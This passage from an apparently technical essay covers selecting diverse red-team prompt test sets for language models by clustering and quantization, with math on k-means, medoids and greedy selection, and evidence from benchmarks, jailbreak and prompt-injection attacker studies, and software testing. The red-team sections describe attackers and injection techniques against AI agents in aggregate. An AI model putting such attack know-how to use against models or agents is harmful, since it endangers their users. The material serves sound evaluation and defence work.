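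Training requires successful attacks that are varied enough that the model doesn't learn only one of them. A few rewordings of the same attack do no harm, so minimizing the mean squared distance over successful attacks is a reasonable default. A grid with several attacks per cell gives much the same result using labels. Farthest-first selection is the riskiest choice because it can select gibberish or mislabeled examples. In a test set, a gibberish prompt wastes one run of the target, but a model trained on mislabeled examples learns the errors in them.

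## Computing and checking a selection

After choosing a criterion, the tester removes copies from the pool, embeds the remaining prompts and perhaps reduces the number of dimensions. The tester then picks starting points, improves them with an algorithm and replaces averages with real prompts. Finally, the tester records the cell weights and reads part of the result. Even some steps that seem routine affect which prompts end up in the test set.

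### Preparing the pool

Removing copies changes *P* unless the tester keeps count of them. In the pool of ten prompts, merging the seven rewordings into one without recording that there were seven would have the same effect as ignoring the cell weights.

To remove near-copies, the tester can use Wilson's scan, which drops any prompt within $\delta$ of one already kept. Each dropped prompt adds one to the count of the nearest kept prompt. This moves its weight by at most $\delta$, so the error of any selection also changes by at most $\delta$, a bound that does not hold without the counts.

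A tester looking for failures may drop the counts on purpose, which changes the reference distribution. If $\delta$ is large enough to merge each group in the clumped pool, only 14 prompts remain, and any ten of them come from ten different groups. But a $\delta$ that large can also merge two attacks that differ in one important phrase.

The tester must then decide what text to embed. Yao and colleagues embedded each benchmark question together with its reference answer or grading criteria, where these existed. A red team could similarly add a description of the harm each prompt is meant to elicit, which would separate prompts with similar wording but different goals. Yao and colleagues also cut off texts at 8,192 tokens (word pieces). In tests of AI agents, this could remove the attack if it appears late in a long document.

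Reducing the number of dimensions makes distances faster to compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed unless it discards some of the variation between them. Principal component analysis discards the directions with the least variation, so it can lose what distinguishes a strategy that appears in only 1% of the pool. Random projection doesn't have this bias, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that it roughly preserves all pairwise distances if it keeps enough dimensions. However, a standard form of the lemma requires about 2,500 dimensions to keep every squared distance among 50,000 prompts within 20% of its original value, so the guarantee allows only a modest reduction from 4,096 coordinates and none from 1,024.

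Karthik and Minzer point out in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (2026) that the k-means objective depends only on distances between data points, so a projection that preserves those distances preserves the objective. The sum of unsquared distances to a center that can lie anywhere doesn't have this property, so proving that a projection preserves it takes a further theorem. When the centers are real prompts, every relevant distance is between two prompts, so that theorem isn't needed.

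### Lloyd's algorithm and its starting points

For *r* = 2 the standard method is Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from *n* points and repeats two steps.

1. Assign each prompt to its nearest point.
2. Move each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the total squared distance. In the first, every prompt either keeps its point or switches to a nearer one. For the second, take a cell *C* of *m* prompts with average $\mu$, and let $\varphi$ be their total squared distance to $\mu$. For any point *x*,

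$$\sum_{y \in C} |y-x|^2 = \varphi + m\,|x-\mu|^2$$

which is smallest when *x* is the average. A pool can be divided into cells in only finitely many ways, and the total falls each time the division changes, so the algorithm eventually stops.

Lloyd's algorithm may stop far from the best selection. Suppose a pool has three pairs of prompts, at 0 and 1, at 10 and 11, and at 20 and 21, and the algorithm starts with points at 0, 1 and 10. The four prompts from 10 to 21 are nearest to the third point, which moves to their average, 15.5. The algorithm then stops, because every prompt is already assigned to its nearest point and every point is at the average of its cell. The total squared distance is 101, but it would be 1.5 with one point in the middle of each pair. Moving the pairs farther apart can make the ratio between these totals as large as we like, and *A Nearly Tight Analysis of Greedy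 k-means++* (2022) notes that Lloyd's algorithm therefore has no guarantee of its own. The remedy is to choose good starting points, since the algorithm never increases the total squared distance from its starting value.

The usual way to do so is k-means++, which draws the first point at random from the pool and each later point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest point already drawn. In the example with three pairs, k-means++ starts with one prompt from each pair about 99% of the time, compared with 40% for three prompts drawn uniformly. It also picks outliers less often than farthest-first selection does. With the twenty lines of gibberish in the clumped pool and a first point in the big group, k-means++ picks gibberish as the second point about 2.5% of the time, whereas farthest-first selection picks it every time.

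Reddy (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio of k-means++ Is 2 ln k + O(1)*, proved that the expected total squared distance from these starting points is at most

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-2}\right) + 5$$

times the best possible. For 500 points this is 18.6, or about 4.3 in units of distance. The previous bound was 41. Reddy also showed that no bound below 15.6 can hold for every pool.

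This guarantee covers only the starting points. Lloyd's algorithm usually improves on them substantially, but *Breathing K-Means* (2020) reports that no theory predicts by how much. In practice, a tester runs the whole procedure from perhaps twenty different starting points and keeps the result with the smallest error.

A popular variant draws several candidates at each step and keeps the one that lowers the total most. *A Nearly Tight Analysis of Greedy k-means++* proves that this variant has a worse worst case than plain k-means++. With $\ell$ candidates per step, the factor can grow almost as fast as $\ell^3 (\log n)^3$.

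### From averages to real prompts

An average of embeddings can't be sent to a model as a prompt. A simple fix, which Yao and colleagues used in one baseline, is to replace each average with the nearest real prompt. For *r* = 2, this is the best choice within the cell because, by the identity above, the total squared distance depends on *x* only through *x*'s distance to the average.

The best prompt for the mean distance is the medoid, which may be a different prompt, as in the earlier cell with prompts at 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5.

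The identity also limits how much the replacement can increase the error. If *x* is a random member of the cell, the expected total squared distance is exactly $2\varphi$, so the total for the member nearest the average is at most $2\varphi$. Using real prompts therefore raises $e_2$ by at most 41%. The increase is close to that limit when all members are about equally far from the average, which is typical in high dimensions. A tester should compute the error after the replacement, because k-means software reports the error for the averages.

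When the criterion is the mean distance, or when the prompts are compared by something like the edit distance between tool sequences, which can't be averaged, the tester can search for medoids directly. *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) describes the most widely used method, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM). PAM first builds a selection one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that lowers the total distance most. It then swaps selected prompts for unselected ones whenever a swap lowers the total, until no swap does.

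A method that needs less computation imitates Lloyd's algorithm by moving each selected prompt to the medoid of its cell. In the example with three pairs, it can get stuck at 0, 1 and 11, with a total distance of 20. Swapping the prompt at 1 for the one at 20 would reduce the total to 3, the best possible, but the method can only replace a prompt with another from the same cell. *BanditPAM* (2020) compared this method with PAM on 500 to 3,000 images of handwritten digits, using five medoids, and found that it ended with a significantly larger total. A test set would have far more than five medoids, so the size of the gap may be different.

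PAM is slow on large pools because even its faster versions take time proportional to $N^2$ for each round of swaps, where $N$ is the number of prompts in the pool. BanditPAM estimates the effect of each swap from a random sample of the pool and stops considering swaps that look clearly bad. In experiments, it returned the same selection as PAM. *BanditPAM++* (2023) is over ten times faster than BanditPAM in some cases, and testers can call it from Python or R.

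### What an algorithm can guarantee

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best selection. Karthik and Minzer note that k-means is NP-hard even when all the points lie in a plane, or when there are only two centers. So no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The best known exact algorithm takes time on the order of $N^{nd+1}$, which is $N^{5001}$ for a selection of 500 prompts in ten dimensions.

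Finding a nearly optimal selection can also be hard. Under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, Karthik and Minzer prove that coming within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the optimum can take time almost exponential in $n/\varepsilon$, and they prove the same for the mean distance. With 500 prompts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n/\varepsilon$ is 5,000. The hard cases in their proofs are artificial, and real pools are probably easier.

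Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee for facility location. At each step, the algorithm adds the prompt that raises the total similarity *F* most. Let $F^*$ be the highest total that *n* prompts can reach.

1. If the current total is *F*, adding all *n* prompts of the best selection would raise it to at least $F^*$.
2. The gain from any prompt shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as the selection gets larger. So at least one of those *n* prompts would add $(F^*-F)/n$ or more by itself.
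3. Each step therefore closes at least 1/*n* of the remaining gap. After *n* steps, at most $(1-1/n)^n$ of the gap is left, which is less than 1/*e*, or 37%.

The greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total similarity. Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser proved this bound in *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float* (1977) for a company choosing where to open bank accounts so that its checks take as long as possible to clear.

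The 63% refers to similarity, and the total distance left by greedy selection can be many times the minimum. Suppose a pool has 50 copies of one request at −1, 50 copies of another at 1, and a single prompt at 0 that combines the two. To choose two prompts, greedy selection first takes the prompt at 0, because its total distance to the others is 100, compared with 101 for a prompt at either end. It then adds a prompt from one end, which leaves a total distance of 50. The best selection takes one prompt from each end and leaves a total distance of 1.

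If similarity is 2 minus distance, greedy selection has a total similarity of 152 out of a possible 201, or 76%. The guarantee holds, and yet the distance is 50 times larger than it needs to be. In general, with similarity $C - |x-y|$ and a best possible mean distance of $e^*$, the guarantee implies only that the greedy selection's mean distance is at most

$$\frac{C}{e} + \left(1-\frac1e\right)e^*$$

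where the plain *e* is the number 2.718. With *C* = 1 and $e^* = 0.05$, the bound is 0.40. With *C* = 2 it is 0.77, although changing *C* affects neither the greedy selection nor the best one. The phantom item in *Distributed Submodular Maximization* plays the same role as *C*. Greedy selection achieves 63% of the best possible reduction from the phantom's loss, and a distant phantom makes that easy.

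Shmoys, Tardos and Aardal make this distinction in *Approximation algorithms for facility location problems* for the version in which each facility has a price. Maximizing profit and minimizing cost have the same best solution, but a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other. Chrobak, Kenyon and Young note in *The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem* that, for a fixed number of facilities, the greedy total can exceed the best total by a factor proportional to the size of the pool, as in the example above.

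The opposite procedure starts with the whole pool and repeatedly removes the prompt whose removal adds least to the total distance. In the example, it discards the copies first and then the prompt at 0, which leaves the best pair. Its approximation factor grows at most like the logarithm of the pool's size. It is a poor choice for the covering radius, however. *Reverse Greedy is Bad for k-Center* (2018) shows that its factor there is roughly proportional to *n*, while the factor for farthest-first selection never exceeds two.

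*A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (2025) shows that the mean distance can also be approximated within a constant factor, in this case just above two. For everyday use, greedy selection followed by PAM's swaps is simpler. In the example, a single swap fixes the selection by replacing the prompt at 0 with one at the uncovered end.

### Memory and time

A full similarity matrix for 50,000 prompts has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 GB at four bytes each. The embeddings, with 4,096 coordinates each, take up about 0.8 GB. Lloyd's algorithm never builds the matrix, because it compares prompts only with the *n* current points.

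Shortening the rows, as Yao and colleagues do, saves most of this memory for greedy facility location but can bring repetition back. With 100 similarities per row, the matrix shrinks to about 40 MB, including the positions of the entries.

A second reason for keeping only some entries in each row of the similarity matrix is that embeddings of unrelated prompts usually have a positive cosine similarity. With the full matrix, the first few prompts therefore captured nearly all the available similarity, and later gains fell by several orders of magnitude. If a row keeps too few entries, however, all candidates have nearly the same gain and the order of selection becomes arbitrary.

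Greedy selection also spends most of its time evaluating candidates that it doesn't choose. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) evaluates only a new random sample of candidates at each step. When choosing 500 prompts from a pool of 50,000, sampling about 460 candidates per step guarantees an expected similarity above 62% of the best possible, compared with 63% for full greedy selection. In the paper's experiments on choosing representative examples, the method came close to the full greedy result with much less computation.

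### Adding prompts to an existing test set

A team that wants to expand its test set from 300 prompts to 400 would rather keep the first 300 so that old results stay comparable. Luschgy and Pagès study greedy quantization sequences, in which each new point minimizes the error while all earlier points stay fixed. If the points must come from the pool and *r* = 1, this is the same as greedy facility location.

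On the interval from 0 to 1 with *r* = 1, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/6, 5/6, 1/3. The points 1/6 and 5/6 could come in either order. The table compares the sequence's mean distance with the optimum for each number of points.

| Points | Greedy sequence | Optimum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 11% |

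The first point is the best single choice but is in the wrong place for a pair, and any nested sequence has this problem. Chrobak and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, no method that only adds points can stay within a factor of less than about two of the optimum at every size.

For large *n*, Luschgy and Pagès prove that the error of a greedy sequence still shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for any distribution with a density on a bounded region, and for many others. In the example with two requests, the factor of 50 disappears as soon as the tester adds a third prompt, so the example is consistent with this result. The error of a sequence built for one value of *r* also shrinks at this rate when measured with any other exponent below *r* + *d*, so in ten dimensions a sequence built for the mean distance does reasonably well for the mean squared distance too.

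The constant in front of the rate is worse than the optimal one. In the reported experiments with *r* = 2, the error was up to 13% above the optimum for the uniform distribution on an interval, up to 16% for a normal distribution in one dimension, and less than 10% for a normal distribution in two dimensions. Such losses could matter more in higher dimensions. For a uniform distribution in ten dimensions, a random sample has an error at most about 5% above the optimum, so a greedy sequence that lost 10% there would be worse than random. *New approach to greedy vector quantization* (2020) adds error bounds that hold for every *n* and faster ways to compute the sequence.

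Because a greedy sequence is ordered, a team that can run only 100 prompts can use the first 100. If *P* has changed, the team can continue the sequence with a new pool, as long as it recomputes all the weights.

### Error from a finite pool

The pool is usually a sample from *P*, so its best selection differs from the best selection for *P*. Liu and Pagès collect and extend the known bounds for *r* = 2. These bounds apply to exact optima whose points may lie anywhere in the space, and the ones for samples assume independent draws. By Pollard's theorem, the basic result, the pool's optimal points approach a set that is optimal for *P* as the pool grows and its Wasserstein distance to *P* shrinks to zero.

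Let *W* be the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between a given pool and *P*. Measuring any selection's error over the pool instead of over *P* changes the error by at most *W*. This bound applies to both the best selection for the pool and the best selection for *P*, so the pool's best selection has an error over *P* at most 2*W* above the optimum.

*W* is large in high dimensions because the pool is a quantizer of *P* with *N* points. If *P* is uniform on a unit ball in ten dimensions, then by the bound from the third section, *W* is at least 0.31 for any pool of 50,000 prompts. The excess could then be 0.6, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

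Another bound doesn't involve the dimension. If *P* lies within distance *R* of the origin, the expected excess in mean squared distance is at most

$$\frac{12\,n R^2}{\sqrt N}$$

The bound is about 27 for 500 prompts from a pool of 50,000 embeddings of length 1, although the squared distance between two such embeddings is at most 4. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require a pool of 360 billion prompts.

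Liu and Pagès also bound how far the points themselves can be from optimal ones. Let $\lambda$ be a lower bound on how sharply the mean squared distance curves upward around every optimal set, and let $e^*$ be the smallest possible $e_2$. For a large enough pool, the squared distance from the pool's optimal points to the nearest optimal set for *P* is at most

$$\frac{8}{\lambda}\left(e^* W + W^2\right)$$

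If $\lambda$ is small, the points can move far without changing the error much. Two pools from the same source may therefore yield quite different test sets that are equally good.

Real pools don't meet these bounds' assumption of independent draws. In Tava's experiment, for example, all the attacks in a run came from the same attacker, so they carry less information about *P* than the same number of independent draws. Because the bounds give so little information at realistic sizes, the tester has to measure the error.

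### Weights and held-out prompts

To check a selection, the tester sets part of the pool aside before selecting anything. A random tenth is enough to estimate the error over *P*. With 1,000 held-out prompts whose distances to the test set have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the standard error of the estimated $e_1$ is about 0.003. Holding out whole requests, or all of one attacker's output, is a harder test that shows how well the selection covers material nobody has collected.

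If the error is much larger on held-out prompts than on the rest of the pool, the pool is too small for the number of prompts selected. The tester can collect a larger pool or select fewer prompts.

Cell weights should be estimated from the pool with all copies counted, or from a fresh sample of *P* if one is available. Estimating small weights accurately requires a large sample. With 10,000 sampled prompts, a weight of 0.002 has a standard error of about 22% of its value.

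The tester should also draw perhaps 100 random selections of the same size and compute their errors on the same held-out prompts. The optimized selection should have a lower error than all of them. If it doesn't, the algorithm may be stuck at a poor local minimum, and more starting points or a round of swaps should help. If these barely change the error, either the pool has no clumps of similar prompts or the embedding scatters them. The tester can check the embedding by seeing whether known rewordings of the same prompt land close together.

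### Stability

The tester can check the algorithm by running the selection again with other random seeds. The lists of prompts will differ, often because one near-copy has replaced another, so comparing the errors is more informative than measuring the overlap between lists. If the error varies by more than a few percent between seeds, the tester needs better starting points. If the errors are similar but the prompts differ by more than swapped near-copies, several selections are about equally good, and a tester looking for failures can combine two of them.

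To test the distance measure, the tester selects prompts with one embedding model, measures their error with another, and again compares it with the error of random selections. If the selection does no better than random under the second model, it depends on how the first model measures similarity. The pair test described earlier can help decide which model to trust.

Embeddings learned from test results need an extra check for how much they depend on the models tested. Yao and colleagues learned one kind of embedding from 18 models' scores on each question, then relearned it from different groups of those models. The rank correlation between the resulting similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark. At the lower end, which questions count as similar depends largely on which models are in the training data.

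### Reading the cells and running samples

A person has to read some of the prompts, because numbers computed from an embedding can't measure what the embedding doesn't capture. The sample to read has 150 prompts, made up of ten random prompts from each of the ten largest cells and the 50 prompts farthest from the test set.

If a large cell contains several attack strategies, the likely cause is the distance measure or too few selected prompts. If its members share only their length, language or a standard opening, the embedding reflects format, and the tester should change the text being embedded. If two large cells contain the same attack, either the selection criterion favors big groups or the tester removed too few near-copies.

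If the farthest prompts include gibberish, and gibberish also ended up in the test set, the pool needs cleaning. If they include real attacks that no selected prompt resembles, the tester can enlarge the test set, use a criterion that gives more weight to long distances, or add those attacks by hand and recompute the weights.

The last check is to run the target on five random prompts from each of the 20 largest cells and see whether prompts from the same cell fail together. If the target fails on 30% of these prompts overall and a prompt's cell doesn't help predict failure, two prompts from the same cell will have the same outcome about 58% of the time ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$). Agreement near that level means the distance is wrong for this target, even if the quantization error is small. Agreement of 90% would support using one prompt per cell.

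With a failure rate of 1%, chance agreement is 98%, and 100 runs will probably produce one failure or none. The tester can then use a graded harm score instead of a yes-or-no result, or run the same prompts on an older model that fails more often. The second option assumes the two models fail for similar reasons, which may not be true after a patch.

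## Evidence from benchmarks, red teaming and software testing

The checks in the last section can show that a selection has a small error on a given pool, but not that a smaller error makes a better test. The most direct evidence on this comes from ordinary benchmarks, where researchers can run many models on every question and compare each model's score on a few questions with its score on all of them.

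### Shorter benchmarks

Yao and colleagues ran 18 models on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. They chose 70 to 200 of the prompts by facility location, which in their version comes close to minimizing the mean squared distance. They predicted each model's average over all 35 benchmarks from its results on the chosen prompts. The selection used only the text of the prompts, apart from one setting that they tuned on 12 of the models at a time.

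The error is the gap between the predicted and the true average, as a percentage of the true average. If a model's true average is 60%, an error of 5% means the prediction was 57% or 63%. The table gives the mean error on models that were not used in the tuning.

| Prompts selected | Random choice | Facility location | k-means, nearest real prompts | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% |
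| 120 | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 14.2% |
| 160 | 8.3% | 5.5% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Facility location's error was 33% to 40% lower than random choice's. Yao and colleagues also measured the error for each of the five skills separately, because an overestimate in mathematics can cancel an underestimate in coding when the scores are averaged. By that measure, random choice had an error of 17% to 21%, and facility location had an error of 11% to 14%.

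The paper's headline figures are normalized, which makes the differences between methods hard to see. For each number of prompts, Yao and colleagues rescaled the errors so that the best method scored 0 and the worst scored 1, then averaged over all the prompt counts they tried. Facility location's normalized overall error is close to zero (the paper gives both 0.008 and 0.03). The worst method, which picks the hardest prompts, had an error of nearly 70%, so differences among the other methods look small on this scale. With 80 prompts, random choice would have a normalized error of only about 0.05, although its raw error was two thirds larger than facility location's.

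Facility location beat all twelve baselines on average, but with 200 prompts, one version of a determinantal point process had a slightly lower overall error, 4.8%.

The random baseline appears to have been unusually weak. If its error came only from chance, the error should have fallen by 37% when the sample grew from 80 to 200 prompts, but it fell by 6%. A likely cause is that the benchmarks differ greatly in size. A random sample of 80 prompts has about 16 from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and usually none from a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The predicted average leaves out any benchmark without a selected prompt, so it is biased as well as noisy.

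Facility location avoided much of this because Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which stops a prompt in one benchmark from representing prompts in another. When they removed this restriction, facility location still clearly beat random choice. They don't report results for a random draw of equal numbers from each benchmark, which would have shown how much of the gain a simple quota can provide.

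The other two columns are less encouraging for quantization. The k-means method optimizes nearly the same criterion as facility location but did no better than random choice overall, so the criterion alone can hardly explain facility location's success. Farthest-first selection did worse than random choice at every size in the table. This agrees with the theory, because the proportions in its samples are far from the pool's and the predictions used no cell weights.

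Yao and colleagues also tried facility location with embeddings learned from the models' scores, a kind of embedding that the last section showed to be unstable. With 80 prompts, the overall error was 14.1%, worse than choosing prompts at random. A tester who uses this method to learn a distance from past test results will need results from many more than 18 models.

They also ranked the 35 benchmarks by how well each one represented those not yet chosen, using only embeddings of the benchmarks' prompts. Near-copies ranked low. The 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest came eighth and the 2024 edition thirty-fourth, while MMLU-Pro came twenty-fifth because the larger MMLU already covered it. Text embeddings can evidently be used to detect that two benchmarks test the same subject, which is easier than detecting that two attacks use the same strategy.

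### When random subsets do as well

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger random baseline, with a proportional share of questions from each benchmark. It also measured distance differently, treating questions as close if a language model gave them similar ratings. The model rated each question from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. The researchers compressed these ratings to three dimensions, ran k-means and kept the question nearest to each center. Their prediction combines an average weighted by cell size with a second estimate from the ratings.

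They tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 questions, and measured the error in percentage points over 95 models. With 71 questions, the selected set had a mean error of 3.2 points and a random set 4.2. With 143 questions the errors were 2.8 and 2.7 respectively, and with 287 they were 1.9 and 2.1. With 573 questions, enough for an accurate estimate, both sets had an error of 1.4, so the selected set no longer had an advantage.

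The errors of the random samples are about what chance predicts. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, a random sample of 71 has a standard error of 5.8 points, which means an average absolute error of about 4.6 points. A random sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size in any dimension, so a selected set's error has to shrink at least as fast for it to remain more accurate as the sets grow.

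On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the selected sets had smaller errors than random ones at all three sizes (5.6, 3.5 and 2.9 points, against 6.6, 5.3 and 3.2). The comparison covered only six models. At the largest size, the cell-weighted average alone had an error of 3.4 points, slightly worse than random, so the advantage there came from the second estimate.

Bean and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing points on the leaderboard, averaging over the three smaller sizes. As the theory would suggest, k-medoids did best, with an error of 3.3 points, against 4.1 for k-means and 5.1 for Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. But these figures don't match the main results, where the k-means version averages 2.6 over the same sizes and random choice averages 3.0. Only the order of the three methods is informative, and the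 figures don't show that k-medoids did worse than random choice.

All these experiments predict average scores, which are easy to predict from a few questions because a model that is good at one subject tends to be good at others. Yao and colleagues found that, across 5,451 models, a single well-chosen subject of MMLU's 57 explained about 86% of the variation in the rest. Rare failures don't follow general ability this way. If a model fails badly on 28 of the leaderboard's 28,659 questions, its score changes by 0.1 points, far less than the error of even the best subset.

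Estimating a low failure rate is also harder in relative terms. If the true rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 573 prompts contains about three failures, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.3 percentage points, more than half the rate. The benchmark results therefore support using quantization to estimate the rate of common failures with a very small test set, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps find rare ones.

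### What red-team studies count as different

Red-team studies examine failures directly, but most measure how varied an attacker's prompts are, not how well a tester selects from them. The studies also use different criteria for deciding whether two attacks are different.

Hu and colleagues measure coverage, as described earlier, by counting distinct successful prompts. A prompt is distinct if it shares at most a third of its pairs of neighboring words with any earlier success. They measure diversity by counting topics, which they identify by clustering the embeddings of up to 1,000 successes in each category.

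One of their experiments is close to the selection problem because it compares a spread-out selection with a random one of the same size. For each category, they collected 5,000 successful attacks and repeatedly removed one of the two with the most similar embeddings until 2,000 remained. They trained one attacker on these and another on 2,000 attacks drawn at random.

| Attacker | Categories covered | Mean success rate | Topic clusters per category |
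|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on a random 2,000 | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on a spread-out 2,000 from 3,000 | 92.9% | 54.9% | 216 |
| Trained on a spread-out 2,000 from 5,000 | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 |

Training on random attacks more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. Training on attacks spread out in embedding space covered nearly twice as many topics as random training, but the success rate was a few percentage points lower and the attacks covered one fewer of the 14 categories. This is good evidence that selection by embedding distance can change what an attacker learns. But the selection and the diversity score both rely on sentence embeddings, so neither would detect an attacker that used one strategy on 346 topics. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they set the thresholds by hand.

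Tava compares attacks on the same request, which removes most differences in topic. While the attacks lost variety, the success rate of first attempts rose from at most 4% to 58–85%. Comparing only attacks of roughly similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%.

In two of the runs, the variety of attacks rose by as much as 41% and 66% before it declined. A tester who collects a pool of attacks from an attacker during its training should therefore keep the early ones, even though few of them succeed.

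The same experiment also shows that distance in an embedding can miss large differences in the variety of attack strategies. Two of the runs ended with nearly the same share of their original distance, 64% and 62%, but the largest family of strategies made up 79% of the successful attacks in the first run and only 32% in the second. The family labels also depend on an embedding, and the distance measurements come from only 26 requests. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing interim results.

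Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, instead count techniques from a published taxonomy of 34 ways to build a hidden instruction for an AI agent. They count a technique as covered if at least one attack that uses it succeeds. Their attacker, AutoPI, can either try every technique or keep improving one attack that already works fairly well. They compared both versions with other attackers on 949 simulated tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

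| Attacker | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, improving one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The success rates come from runs in which the attackers used roughly equal computation, and the technique counts come from runs in which the competing attackers had more attempts. The attacker with the lowest success rate covered the most techniques. Climbing the Hill had the highest success rate, but over 99% of its successes used the same technique. Damianakis and Psounis quote a similar result from another study, ASPIRE. In that study, a search that only refined successful attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

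Coverage counts need careful interpretation because they depend on how many successes an attacker has and on who drew up the list of techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from 31 techniques against 22 to about 23 against 20. AutoPI also wrote its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them, so Damianakis and Psounis measured variety with two embedding models that don't use the taxonomy. Across all tasks, PIMiner matched AutoPI's variety under one model and exceeded it under the other.

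Coverage becomes almost impossible to measure when the target is more robust. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each attacker succeeded on only four to six tasks. With so few successes, a difference the size of AutoPI's lead over its closest competitor (nine techniques to seven) could depend on a single attack.

The number of unique attacks also differs from the success rate. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a new attacker with a 92% success rate found 134 unique attacks, while an earlier method of the same type found 17.

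*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing 35 prompts from a pool of 65 to start an automated search. Two methods used embeddings, one to make the set varied and the other to make it uniform. The other two chose the prompts with the lowest or highest initial refusal rates. After 20 rounds, the search from the uniform set had improved little and had done worse than the search from the highest-refusal prompts. The search from the varied set progressed slightly faster than the search from the lowest-refusal prompts.

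Variety at the start therefore mattered more than early success. The positive effect was small, though, and the experiment used one target. Any two sets of 35 prompts from a pool of 65 also share at least five, which makes differences between the sets harder to detect. The result concerns the starting prompts for a search, which can later move away from them, unlike a fixed test set.

### Spreading tests out in software

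Software testers have argued about a similar question for two decades. Many programs that take numbers as input can be tested by running them on random inputs and checking for failures. In 2004, Chen, Leung and Mak proposed adaptive random testing, which assumes that failing inputs tend to lie in connected regions. If a test passes, its neighbors will probably pass too, so the next test should be elsewhere. At each step, the best-known version draws ten random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests, which is farthest-first selection on a small random sample.

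We can bound how much such a method could gain over random testing. Suppose the failing inputs occupy a region that makes up a fraction $\theta$ of the input space, and the tester has no idea where it is. Each test then has a probability of at most about $\theta$ of landing in the region, so $n$ tests find the failure with probability at most $n\theta$. For random tests the probability is $1-(1-\theta)^n$, which is smaller because some of them land in areas that earlier tests already covered.

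Random testing needs $1/\theta$ tests on average to find the failure. Adding up the probabilities that the failure is still hidden after 0, 1, 2, ... tests shows that no other method can need fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\theta}+1\right)$$

on average. For a region that fills 1% of the space, that is 50.5 tests instead of 100. Spreading the tests out can save at most about half of them.

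With a fixed number of tests, the advantage depends on how rare the failure is. The table gives the probability of finding a failure with 500 tests.

| Share of inputs that fail | Random tests | Best possible spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

For very rare failures there is almost nothing to gain, because 500 random tests seldom overlap in a way that matters.

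Arcuri and Briand (2011) made a strong case against the method in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* They argued that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unrealistically high failure rates. They then ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 programs in which they had planted errors. With a small test set of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Once they counted the time spent computing distances, it was far worse than random testing, even on simple programs. On a short program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while the adaptive method took too long to be usable.

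The method is slow because it compares each candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates per step, *n* tests require about $5n^2$ distance calculations. A failure that affects one input in a million takes at least half a million tests to find on average, and therefore more than a trillion distance calculations, which take much more computation than running a simple program.

This objection matters little for language models. Choosing 500 prompts from a pool of 50,000 by farthest-first selection takes 25 million distance calculations, which a computer can do in seconds, while running the target on one prompt and judging the answer may take several seconds. Embedding the prompts takes more computation, but the tester does it only once.

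The objection about small gains is more serious, but it assumes that random tests are spread evenly over the places where failures might be. This is roughly true when a program generates numbers at random, but not when tests are drawn from a clumped pool like the one in the section on criteria. There, farthest-first selection was far more likely than random choice to find a failure confined to a small group. If red-team testers gain more from spreading tests out than software testers have, it will be because their pools are so repetitive.

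### A trial that would settle it

None of these studies compares test sets chosen by quantization with test sets chosen at random from the same pool of red-team prompts, by counting the distinct failures each set finds on new models. This comparison would be straightforward to run, because the same results can be used to evaluate every selection method.

1. Collect about 20,000 prompts from several sources, such as a contest, two or more attack generators and ordinary use. Keep the prompts that failed as attacks. Remove gibberish before any selection, so that no method gains or loses from it.
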